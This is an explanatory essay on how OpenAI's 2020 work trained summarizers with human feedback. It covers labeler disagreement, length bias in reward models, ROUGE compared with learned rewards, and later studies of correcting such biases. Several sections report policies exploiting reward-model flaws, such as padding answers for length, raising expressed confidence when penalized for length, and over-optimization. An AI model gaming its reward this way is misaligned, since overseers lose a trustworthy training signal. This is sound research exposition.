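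Collecting several labels for each comparison may not be enough to teach a reward model where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two options in a pair about as far apart when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models had trained on every labeler's choice. Training a policy on such a reward pushes it as hard toward one side of a dispute as toward a summary that everyone prefers.

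### When labelers make the same mistake

Extra labels can average out random mistakes but can't correct a habit that labelers share. If the 2019 labelers did select copied sentences automatically, asking five of them instead of one would have made the labels more consistent without making them better. The researchers could notice the problem only by judging summaries themselves.

In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), labelers failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences. Reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels with no visible change in the usual evaluation scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the situation, and some no preference. If so, the simple 83% model is wrong to attribute all disagreement among labelers to misjudging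 a right answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether labels also shift with a person's state during the work, though this remains a hypothesis.

Better tools might make careful judgment easier. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface that breaks long texts into claims and highlights related ones so that people can compare them directly. Its designers wanted it to help both careful labelers and those who rush. The interpretations that labelers wrote in 2020 had a similar purpose, since labelers had to work out what a summary meant before choosing it. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test that step separately, so its contribution to the higher agreement is unknown.

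## How much better were the summaries of 2020?

In 2019, labelers preferred the summaries of OpenAI's 60,000-label model to the TL;DR references on 96% of posts. OpenAI used more careful labelers in 2020, and *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its post about the later work, reports that they preferred the best model's summaries only 70% of the time. The lower figure doesn't mean that the summaries got worse. The 2020 references had passed a quality filter, the models had stopped writing summaries much longer than people's, and the 2019 figure came from majority votes, which exaggerate preferences.

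Stiennon and colleagues never had labelers compare the 2019 models with the new ones, although a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked for that comparison. The size of the improvement between the two years is therefore unknown. The 2020 experiments measure how much human feedback improved models of the same generation.

### Results on Reddit posts

Each model summarized TL;DR posts it had not seen in training. Labelers then compared each summary with the reference, which the post's author had written. The model's score was the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its summary, so a score of 50% would mean they liked the model's summaries and the references equally. All the models chose the most probable token at every step, because the researchers found that this gave better summaries than random sampling.

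| Parameters | Training | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | imitation only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion | imitation, then human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7 billion | imitation, then human feedback | 70% |

The smallest model in the table had a higher win rate (61%) than one about ten times its size (43%). Using the Bradley-Terry formula, we can estimate how the two would do against each other. Their win rates correspond to log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) of 0.45 and −0.28. The difference of 0.73 implies that labelers would prefer the small feedback model's summary about 67% of the time. This assumes that preferences are consistent enough for a single quality score to predict them.

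The supervised model's 43% is about what we should expect from imitation. A model that copies the style of Reddit users can write almost as well as they do, but is unlikely to write better. Both models trained on feedback exceeded that level.

The supervised baselines were reasonably strong. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way on CNN/DM had slightly better ROUGE scores than the best published systems of mid-2019. But the researchers compared their models with few outside systems. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) asked for more, particularly PEGASUS, a summarizer from Google. Stiennon and colleagues explained that they had a limited budget for human evaluation, and that PEGASUS was a much smaller model whose summaries of similar Reddit posts people had already rated below the references.

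A more basic concern is that the judges, as in 2019, came from the same workforce that supplied the training comparisons. This is less serious for 2020 because the labelers' choices matched those of the researchers much more closely than in 2019, but no independent group of readers confirmed the 61% or the 70%.

### How much of the gain was length?

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write them. OpenAI reports that the policies "converged to the longest allowable length", which was 48 tokens. The references ranged from 24 to 48 tokens, so a model's summary could be up to twice as long as the reference it was compared with.

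Whether a longer summary is better depends on what it is for. It can cover more of the post, which a reader might reasonably want. But a model could also raise its win rate just by filling the available space, so the researchers estimated what the win rate would be if both summaries were the same length.

They fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It predicts which summary wins from two pieces of information, the policy that wrote each one and the ratio of their lengths:

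log-odds that A beats B = score of A's policy − score of B's policy + c × log(length of A / length of B)

The fit gives a score for each policy and a value of c, which represents the effect of length. To compare two policies at equal length, the researchers set the length ratio to 1. Its logarithm is then zero, so the last term disappears.

Suppose the feedback model scores 0.62 higher than the references, its summary is 25% longer, and c is 1. These values are invented to match the published result. The log-odds are then 0.62 + log 1.25 = 0.84, which gives a win rate of 70%. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.62 and the win rate is 65%.

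Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score from 70% to about 65%. Its lead over an even split fell from 20 points to about 15, so length explains about a quarter of that lead. Length would explain less than a fifth of the model's gain over the 12-billion-parameter supervised model, which scored 43%, although the same correction might also change the supervised model's score.

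The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever model wrote the summary, but extra words surely help more in a summary that uses them well. And since the feedback models nearly always wrote close to the limit, the data contain few short summaries from them, so the estimate depends heavily on the form of the regression. The researchers also grouped summaries by length and found that the feedback model did better than the supervised baseline at every length they examined. That comparison doesn't depend on the form of the regression, and it makes length unlikely to be the main cause of the feedback model's advantage.

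### What had improved?

In a separate evaluation, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the post's important information they included), accuracy (whether the post supported their statements), coherence (how easy they were to read on their own), and overall quality. The models trained with human feedback did better than the supervised baselines on all four, with the largest gain in coverage.

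The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the references. The researchers did not adjust these figures for length, which probably helped the feedback model, since longer summaries can cover more points. Length is a poor explanation for the gain in accuracy, however, because longer summaries contain more statements that could be wrong.

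Copying doesn't explain the gain either. Feedback only slightly changed the amount of copying, measured by shared word pairs. The 6.7-billion-parameter model copied less than its supervised baseline but won more comparisons.

These results don't show that the model could summarize better than a capable person. Reddit users wrote the references quickly and for free, and fewer than a quarter of them earned a perfect score. OpenAI concluded that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the references in both datasets were "not the highest possible quality". Labelers also found inaccurate statements in the feedback models' summaries.

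### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues next applied the Reddit models to CNN/DM without further training. Its news articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. Pretraining had included news articles, but all the reference summaries and human judgments used to train the models came from Reddit.

Labelers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7 because their lengths varied too much between systems for direct comparisons to be fair. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25, whereas the supervised model of the same size, also trained only on Reddit, averaged about 4.4. Feedback on Reddit summaries evidently improved the model's news summaries too.

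The next table compares the feedback model with systems designed for news. T5 is a Google language model fine-tuned on CNN/DM. The last column is a rough estimate of each system's rating if its summaries had averaged 175 characters, as the feedback model's did. The estimate applies the relation between length and rating for lead-3, 0.34 points per 100 characters, to every system.

| Source of summary | Average characters | Average rating | Estimate at 175 characters |
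|---|---|---|---|
| feedback model trained on TL;DR | 175 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| supervised model trained on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| references | 314 | 5.54 | 5.07 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 5.44 |
| lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 5.21 |

The feedback model ranks last by raw ratings. After adjustment for length, only T5 ranks above it, and lead-3's rating falls by a full point. OpenAI similarly reports that the feedback model's summaries were rated higher than the references when length was controlled. Lead-3 beats the references partly because the references are website highlights that often leave out information given in the headline.

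The adjusted numbers are not reliable enough to rank the systems. They extrapolate a straight line a long way, especially for lead-3, which would have to lose nearly two-thirds of its text. Nobody rated a 175-character version of the first three sentences, and a real one might be worse than the estimate because it would have to stop mid-sentence or drop a sentence. We also don't know how good the feedback model's summaries would have been if they were longer. The researchers suggested they would improve, because the model's longer summaries rated higher than its shorter ones, but it was trained with a limit of 48 tokens.

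Two reviewers read these results less favorably. One thought they showed that training on the target domain was still necessary. Another asked whether lead-3's win meant that the learned models were ineffective on news or that the dataset was unsuitable for serious research. T5's 5.92 partly supports the first reviewer, since T5 had trained on news and stays ahead even after the adjustment. But the supervised CNN/DM model had also trained on news, and its summaries scored only 0.15 points higher than the feedback model's while being over 70% longer. T5 also differs from the OpenAI models in architecture and pretraining, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to news training.

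### ROUGE and reward models on the same samples

In 2019, Böhm and colleagues compared a learned reward with ROUGE by using each in a single abstractive system and asking people to rate summaries of 20 articles. Stiennon and colleagues instead used best-of-N sampling from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, with N as high as 2,048. They selected summaries with ROUGE, with the two main reward models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters), and with an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about three-quarters as much data.

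Labelers judged the summaries that each score picked as best from N samples, for increasing values of N. If a score is a good guide to quality, choosing from more samples should give better summaries. With ROUGE, quality stopped improving at a smaller N than with any of the reward models, peaked at a substantially lower level, and began to fall sooner.

This is a fair test because all the scores were used to choose from the same model's samples, so differences in architecture or training couldn't affect the result. Even the reward model trained on less data beat ROUGE, so the result didn't depend on having the best one.

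ROUGE even had access to each post's reference summary, which the reward models did not use. But the reference also limits ROUGE, because the highest-scoring summary possible is the reference itself or another arrangement of its words. If one of the samples matched the reference exactly, ROUGE would select it, and labelers would have no reason to prefer it to the reference. A reward model does not have this limit, because it can score a summary above the reference for covering something the reference left out, such as how recently the couple in the post about the beach date had met.

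### What if they had trained a policy on ROUGE?

Stiennon and colleagues did not use PPO to train any policy on ROUGE, and a NeurIPS reviewer considered this a major gap. The reviewer argued that if such a policy had performed as well as the one trained on human feedback, collecting the feedback would have been pointless. The reviewer also suspected that ROUGE might agree with people better than the paper claimed, since the feedback models had high ROUGE scores. But on TL;DR, the feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models that labelers liked much less.

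The best-of-N experiment only partly fills the gap, because choosing summaries by ROUGE is different from training on it. When the summary with the highest ROUGE score is chosen from 2,048 samples, it can win by matching accidental details of the reference. If the reference for the beach post contains "terrified", a sample with that word has an advantage over one with "nervous". A policy trained with PPO doesn't receive the reference as input, so it has to learn what scores well on average over many posts, such as including the main event or writing at a typical length. Some of ROUGE's errors on individual summaries would cancel out during training.

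The two methods also differ in how far they move from the starting model. By the formula for best-of-N, choosing from 2,048 samples gives a KL divergence of

log 2,048 − 2,047 / 2,048 = 6.6 nats

PPO took the largest feedback policy to a KL divergence of 14 nats. More optimization would also give a policy more opportunity to exploit ROUGE's systematic faults. A model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone exploited them by producing sentence fragments. But their network was much smaller and they used no KL penalty, so a large pretrained model might not have failed in the same way.

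Later evidence from another task is surprisingly favorable to word overlap. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow general instructions, with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is an older metric from machine translation, similar to ROUGE. It measures what share of an answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference, and penalizes answers that are too short.

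With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the better one), and always choosing the longer answer matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU when each had a single reference.

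The researchers then trained three models with each reward, using the same algorithm and the same 5,000 instructions. The table gives their average scores on four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge. The supervised models imitated the references that BLEU used.

| Starting model | Supervised | BLEU reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
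| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU was close to the learned reward, although slightly behind it on both Qwen models. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models, and agreed with each other only moderately. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally good, but their measure counts ties as successes for BLEU. The second annotator preferred the learned-reward model's answer in the other 47.5% of pairs, which is more often than they preferred BLEU's if more than 5% of pairs were ties.

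Even so, the experiment shows that word overlap can be a useful reward, and suggests that its usefulness depends on the strength of the model that wrote the reference. BLEU agreed with people more than 72% of the time when it used a single reference from one of the strongest language models. Agreement dropped to 60.9% when the reference came from a weak model with 500 million parameters, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer.

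The reference summaries in TL;DR were mediocre. A policy trained on ROUGE in 2020 might have learned to write fluent summaries about as good as those of the Reddit users, but imitation had already come close to that. People would probably not have preferred its summaries to the references 70% of the time. With excellent references, the result could have been quite different, and it might have been more useful for the labelers to write summaries than to compare them.

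### Writing summaries instead of comparing them

The 2020 test of feedback against imitation was unequal because the feedback models had about 65,000 careful comparisons from trained labelers, while the supervised models had only summaries written by Reddit users. A fairer baseline would have used the same amount of labelers' time to write good summaries, then trained a model to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it would have been too expensive.

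If writing a new summary took twice as long as comparing two, labelers could have written roughly 32,000 summaries in the time they spent on 65,000 comparisons. That is about a quarter of the 123,169 examples in the filtered TL;DR dataset, but the summaries could have been much better, as they were when researchers later hired freelance writers to summarize CNN/DM articles.

A model trained on summaries written by the labelers might also have beaten the Reddit references. In that case, some of the advantage credited to human feedback would come from using trained, paid people. There is still a good argument for comparisons, because imitation teaches a model to write like the labelers, and people can often recognize a summary that is better than any they would have written. Measuring how much this helped on TL;DR would require training a model on the labelers' summaries and comparing the results.

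Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter's *Balancing the Budget* (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed number of training examples, up to 20,000, between summaries to imitate and comparisons. It used the same Reddit summaries and the comparisons that OpenAI had released. With fewer than 1,000 examples, imitation alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons. On summarization, 5,000 examples with a quarter for imitation did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for imitation. Dropping imitation altogether made the results worse.

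This supports the two-stage approach of 2020, but it doesn't supply the missing baseline. The study still used the original Reddit summaries as the examples to imitate, so it compares careful judgments with the same mediocre writing. Raghavendra and colleagues also used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO, and they replaced the human judges with a language model, GPT-4o. They told it to prefer concise summaries of no more than two or three sentences, whereas the 2020 labelers had tended to prefer longer ones.

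The main budget also assumes that a written summary and a comparison cost the same. The researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a comparison, so the assumption is reasonable for ordinary labeling work. It may be less accurate for work as closely supervised as OpenAI's. When the researchers varied the relative costs on two other tasks, mathematics and instruction following, spending more on comparisons after some initial imitation was usually still worthwhile.

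*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compared training on feedback with training on high-quality human writing in long-form question answering. The feedback models first imitated 1,000 human-written answers and then trained on feedback for another 2,800 examples, while a supervised model trained on human-written answers to all of the training questions. At 15 minutes per answer, the additional 2,800 would take about 700 hours to write, and the researchers note that the supervised model needed much more annotation than the feedback models. If the supervised model tied or narrowly won, feedback would therefore still have the advantage in annotation time, but the design can't show which method is better for the same amount of work.

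### What the improvement cost

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. One reviewer pointed out that many researchers did not have the compute for this, and that OpenAI had presumably repeated such runs many times during development. The system also required pretraining, reward models, and thousands of hours of labelers' time.

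OpenAI argued that training on human feedback was more cost-effective than building a larger model. Its 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model did better than a supervised model with 12 billion parameters, and needs roughly a ninth of the computation to write each token. The labels and training are paid for once, while the savings grow with every summary, so the argument is strong for a company with many users. A laboratory that wants to summarize a few thousand documents could easily spend less by using the larger supervised model.

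The resources required also help explain why the comparisons were incomplete. A PPO run on ROUGE would have needed no new training labels, but it would have used a lot of computation, and labelers would then have had to spend more time judging the results. Such experiments now take much less GPU time. All the training for *BLEUBERI*, including exploratory runs, took 1,357 GPU-hours on newer hardware, or about 57 GPU-days.

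The Reddit results come from a narrow range of subjects. About two-thirds of the posts in the filtered dataset concerned relationships. These posts tend to tell a personal story and end with a question, so a model can learn a fairly standard way to summarize them, by stating who is involved, what went wrong, and what the writer wants to know. Stiennon and colleagues took the good ratings on CNN/DM as a sign that their models had not become too specialized. News articles are very different from relationship posts, but they are also among the easiest documents to summarize, since the main points usually come first. The experiments provide no evidence about texts whose main points are harder to find, such as court judgments or scientific papers.

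## What had the reward model learned, and where was it wrong?

In the best-of-N experiment, selecting with reward models gave better summaries than selecting with ROUGE from the same samples. Stiennon and colleagues also checked how well each score predicts a labeler's choice between two summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so a score couldn't do well just by being higher for the better model's summaries, as it might have in Böhm and colleagues' test.

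The table shows how often the summary ranked higher by each score was also the one a labeler chose. The first three columns use TL;DR posts and the last uses CNN/DM articles. "Log probability" means ranking summaries by the probability the 6.7B supervised baseline assigns them, where B stands for billion parameters.

| Compared with a labeler | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B feedback | 6.7B supervised, news |
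|---|---|---|---|---|
| another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| panel of at least three labelers | 74.4% | 73.1% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| log probability | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

On summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline, the larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. This is plausible because individual labelers make their own mistakes, while the reward model learned from about 65,000 choices by many people. A panel of labelers, which also averages out individual mistakes, predicted the choice better than either. ROUGE was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, which is in line with the weak correlations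 Böhm and colleagues had found.

The larger reward model also nearly matched labelers on news, although it had never trained on news summaries. But simply choosing the longer news summary worked 62.4% of the time, so this transfer is less impressive than it looks. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the 1.3B reward model's agreement with labelers on news. That is the figure for length in the paper's own table, so it is probably a slip.)

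### Why did agreement fall as the summaries improved?

Every measure in the table except length did worse on the feedback model's summaries than on the supervised baselines' summaries. Labelers also agreed with one another less, which suggests the pairs were harder to judge. Training had pushed the policy toward a narrower range of summaries, most of them decent. If the difference in reward between two summaries shrinks from 1 to 0.3, the predicted share of people choosing the higher-scoring one falls from 73% to 57%.

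To estimate how much of the decline comes from harder pairs, we can again assume that labelers make independent mistakes. Labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time on the 1.3B supervised model's summaries, which implies that each picks the majority's favorite 80% of the time. They agreed 60.4% of the time on the feedback model's summaries, which implies 73%. Even a perfect reward model could not match a single labeler more often than this, and the limits are lower if some pairs are harder than others. The limit's lead over chance falls by about a quarter, from 30 points to 23. If the reward model's lead had shrunk in proportion, it would have agreed with labelers about 66% of the time, not the observed 62.3%. That difference is small given the uncertainty, particularly the standard error of 5.9 points in the labelers' 60.4%.

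ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell further than this explains. A proportional decline would have left it at about 56%, but it ended at 49.9%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Labelers preferred the feedback model's summaries to the references most of the time, which probably explains the extra drop. Similarity to a mediocre reference helps identify the better of two summaries when the other is worse than the reference, but not when both are better than it.

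Log probability has a similar problem, since the supervised baseline gives high probabilities to typical Reddit summaries. It also favors shorter summaries, because each additional token multiplies a summary's probability by a number below 1. In comparisons between the feedback model's samples, the longer summary had the higher log probability about 30% of the time, whereas labelers preferred it 56% of the time.

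Research on summarization metrics supports the idea that their reliability depends more on how similar the candidates are than on how good they are. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) found that metrics agree with one another across the full range of quality but disagree within any narrow band, whether low, average or high. When *SQuALITY* (2022) pooled human-written and model-written summaries, every metric correlated substantially with human judgments, but the correlations within each group were weak. The problem also affects the ranking of whole systems, which ROUGE was supposed to do fairly well. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments is near zero when systems' scores are as close as they commonly are in researchers' comparisons.

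A serious difficulty for any reward is that it has to make finer distinctions to remain useful as training makes a policy's summaries better and more alike.

### Would more labels or a larger model help?

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

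At these rates, going from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters (about 2.4 doublings) should add a little over 4 points of accuracy. Getting the same gain from labels would take almost four doublings, or nearly a million comparisons instead of 65,000. Labels are expensive, so a larger model was the more practical choice for a company with enough computing power. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because disagreement among labelers limits how well any model can predict their choices, and the 6.7B model was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

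Some of the variation between reward models came from chance differences in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the last layer. The researchers therefore trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on development data.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the benefit of size with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two larger models wrote better summaries than the 1.3B model OpenAI had released, but the judge was GPT-3.5 rather than a person. The policies also grew along with the reward models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a larger reward model.

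At a much larger scale, the benefit depends on what the reward model judges. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. Bigger models and more data consistently improved the detection of deceptive features in answers, but there was no such trend on tests of subjective preference, which used the opinions of a limited number of people or AI systems. Judging a summary involves both, since a labeler has to notice an invented fact and decide whether it matters more than a missing one.

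### What did the reward model notice?

Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better, and counted how often each reward model gave that one the higher score. They did this because an accuracy of 70% doesn't show what a model responds to.

| Intended to be better | Intended to be worse | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original summary | same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
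| post's title | another title from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| first three sentences | same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| reference | reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| post's title | same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| reference | first three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| reference | three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

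Both reward models nearly always caught reversed roles, a mistake that ROUGE-1 can miss entirely. But a summary with reversed roles may sound odd by itself, so this doesn't prove that the models compared it with the post. The title test is better evidence that they did, because another title from the same forum is just as fluent and probably about a similar subject.

The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the question was wrong there. The smaller model still scored the summary with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned from the many relationship posts in its training data that good summaries end with a question, but not when the question belongs there. The larger model did much better but still got a quarter of the pairs wrong.

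The larger reward model made some mistakes more often. Repeating a title adds no information, but the 6.7B model gave the repeated version a higher score 41.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the 1.3B model. It was also worse at distinguishing a reference summary from three random sentences. The summaries compared in training came from models and Reddit users, who would rarely write the same sentence twice, so the reward model had few examples showing that repetition is bad. Its average accuracy on ordinary summaries could therefore improve while this error remained, and a policy trained on its scores might exploit it.

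The researchers also had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the improved one 85.6% of the time. The 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher 83.7% of the time.

The reward model was sensitive to one-word edits but could score them wrongly. Changing "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl who chose someone else raised the reward by 0.82. In another post, the writer showed a friend a picture of a tarantula and the friend smashed the phone. The summary said the writer had lost a good friend, and a labeler corrected this to a good phone. The correction lowered the reward by 0.64, which means the model predicted that people would prefer the uncorrected version 65% of the time.

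### A bias toward longer summaries

The edits also provide the clearest evidence of length bias. This table shows how often the reward models and people preferred the improved version.

| Effect of the edit | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

These figures come from the appendix table that separates the edits by length. The main text gives slightly different ones. For edits that shortened the summary, for example, it gives 62.6% for the 6.7B model and 76.4% for people.

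People also preferred edits more often when they made the summary longer, perhaps because adding a missing fact usually helps more than cutting a phrase. But people's rates for longer and shorter edits differ by about 12 points, while the 6.7B model's differ by 23. The model matched people when an improvement added words but often rejected one that removed them. The overall averages partly hide this weakness because about three-quarters of the edits made summaries longer. With equal numbers of each kind, the model would have averaged 78% and people 82%.

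The bias is harder to see in ordinary pairs. The 6.7B reward model chose the longer of two feedback summaries 59.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for labelers. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because labelers' random mistakes pull their rate toward 50%. A model that perfectly matched their underlying preferences would also choose the longer summary more often than they do. The edit test avoids this problem because the model did worse on it than individual people, even with their mistakes counted.

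The 48-token limit restricted how far a policy could exploit the bias toward longer summaries in 2020. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between their 6.7B human-feedback and supervised models to length. Later chatbots could write much longer responses.

### Length as a shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length bias in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences about dialogue. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters.

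To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. An increase within a bin can't come from a large change in length. The table gives the share of the total reward gain that remained within bins, and win rates against the supervised model.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
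| accuracy of choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| win rate with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| win rate with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward was

1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens would earn a reward of 0.75, regardless of its content. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as those trained on the learned rewards.

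The experiment leaves open whether the learned rewards captured anything useful besides length, because language models judged the answers and may favor long ones. Length alone doesn't explain the wins either. The longest of every eight WebGPT answers sampled from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

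The 2% figure for WebGPT is also fragile, because PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, which left few answers of similar length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the share not due to length was 15%.

The more lasting contribution explains how a slight preference for length in the data becomes a strong one in the reward model. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, but the reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers tracked individual training examples, the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most of them. The few pairs they predicted correctly with high confidence were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, while their high-confidence errors were mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn it from a few clear examples even while it predicts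 the rest poorly.

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward but reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. Evidently, a less accurate reward model can train a better policy if its remaining errors are harder to exploit.

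### Do newer reward models have the same bias?

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length and with a wordier correct one, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An unbiased reward model should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often.

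The oldest reward model scored wordy answers too high. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent that bias, scored them lower, sometimes so much lower that a shorter wrong answer beat a longer correct one. A test that checks only for a bias toward long answers would miss this overcorrection.

Policies can still become much wordier during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO, which judges each answer against others to the same prompt, doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to take length into account, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The model therefore didn't need most of the additional text to score well.

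### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a penalty for each token, but this assumes that every extra token inflates the reward by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to learn the relation between length and reward, which may be nonlinear. This improved benchmark results with both best-of-N sampling and Direct Preference Optimization. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the reward model's training to reduce its reliance on length, and reports better results than an ordinary length penalty.

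Correcting the reward after training can also help. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts that removing the part of the reward predicted by length raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. But a correction based on the average relation between length and reward across many prompts may not work for a particular prompt, which matters for best-of-N sampling because it always compares answers to the same prompt.

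Fein and colleagues therefore remove length from the network's internal representation. They average the vectors the reward model produces for wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. For any new answer with vector h, they calculate

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

and compute the reward from the corrected vector. The subtraction removes whatever part of h lies along p and leaves the rest alone.

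In the oldest reward model, the correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, they picked a correct one 62.8% of the time, up only slightly from 62.1%. The correction works only for faults that a single direction captures well. It couldn't reduce the models' tendency to favor answers that agree with a user's mistake without also reducing useful agreement.

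Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. If a reward model favors both long and confident answers, a policy penalized for length can still increase its reward by expressing more confidence.

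Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reliably show this, because the trained policy will write different answers. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select the best of many samples, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery together.

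## What happens when a summarizer is optimized too far against a learned reward?

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, some much further than others, and had labelers judge the summaries. With more optimization, the summaries improved at first and then got much worse, while the reward model kept scoring them higher, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

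### The 2020 experiment

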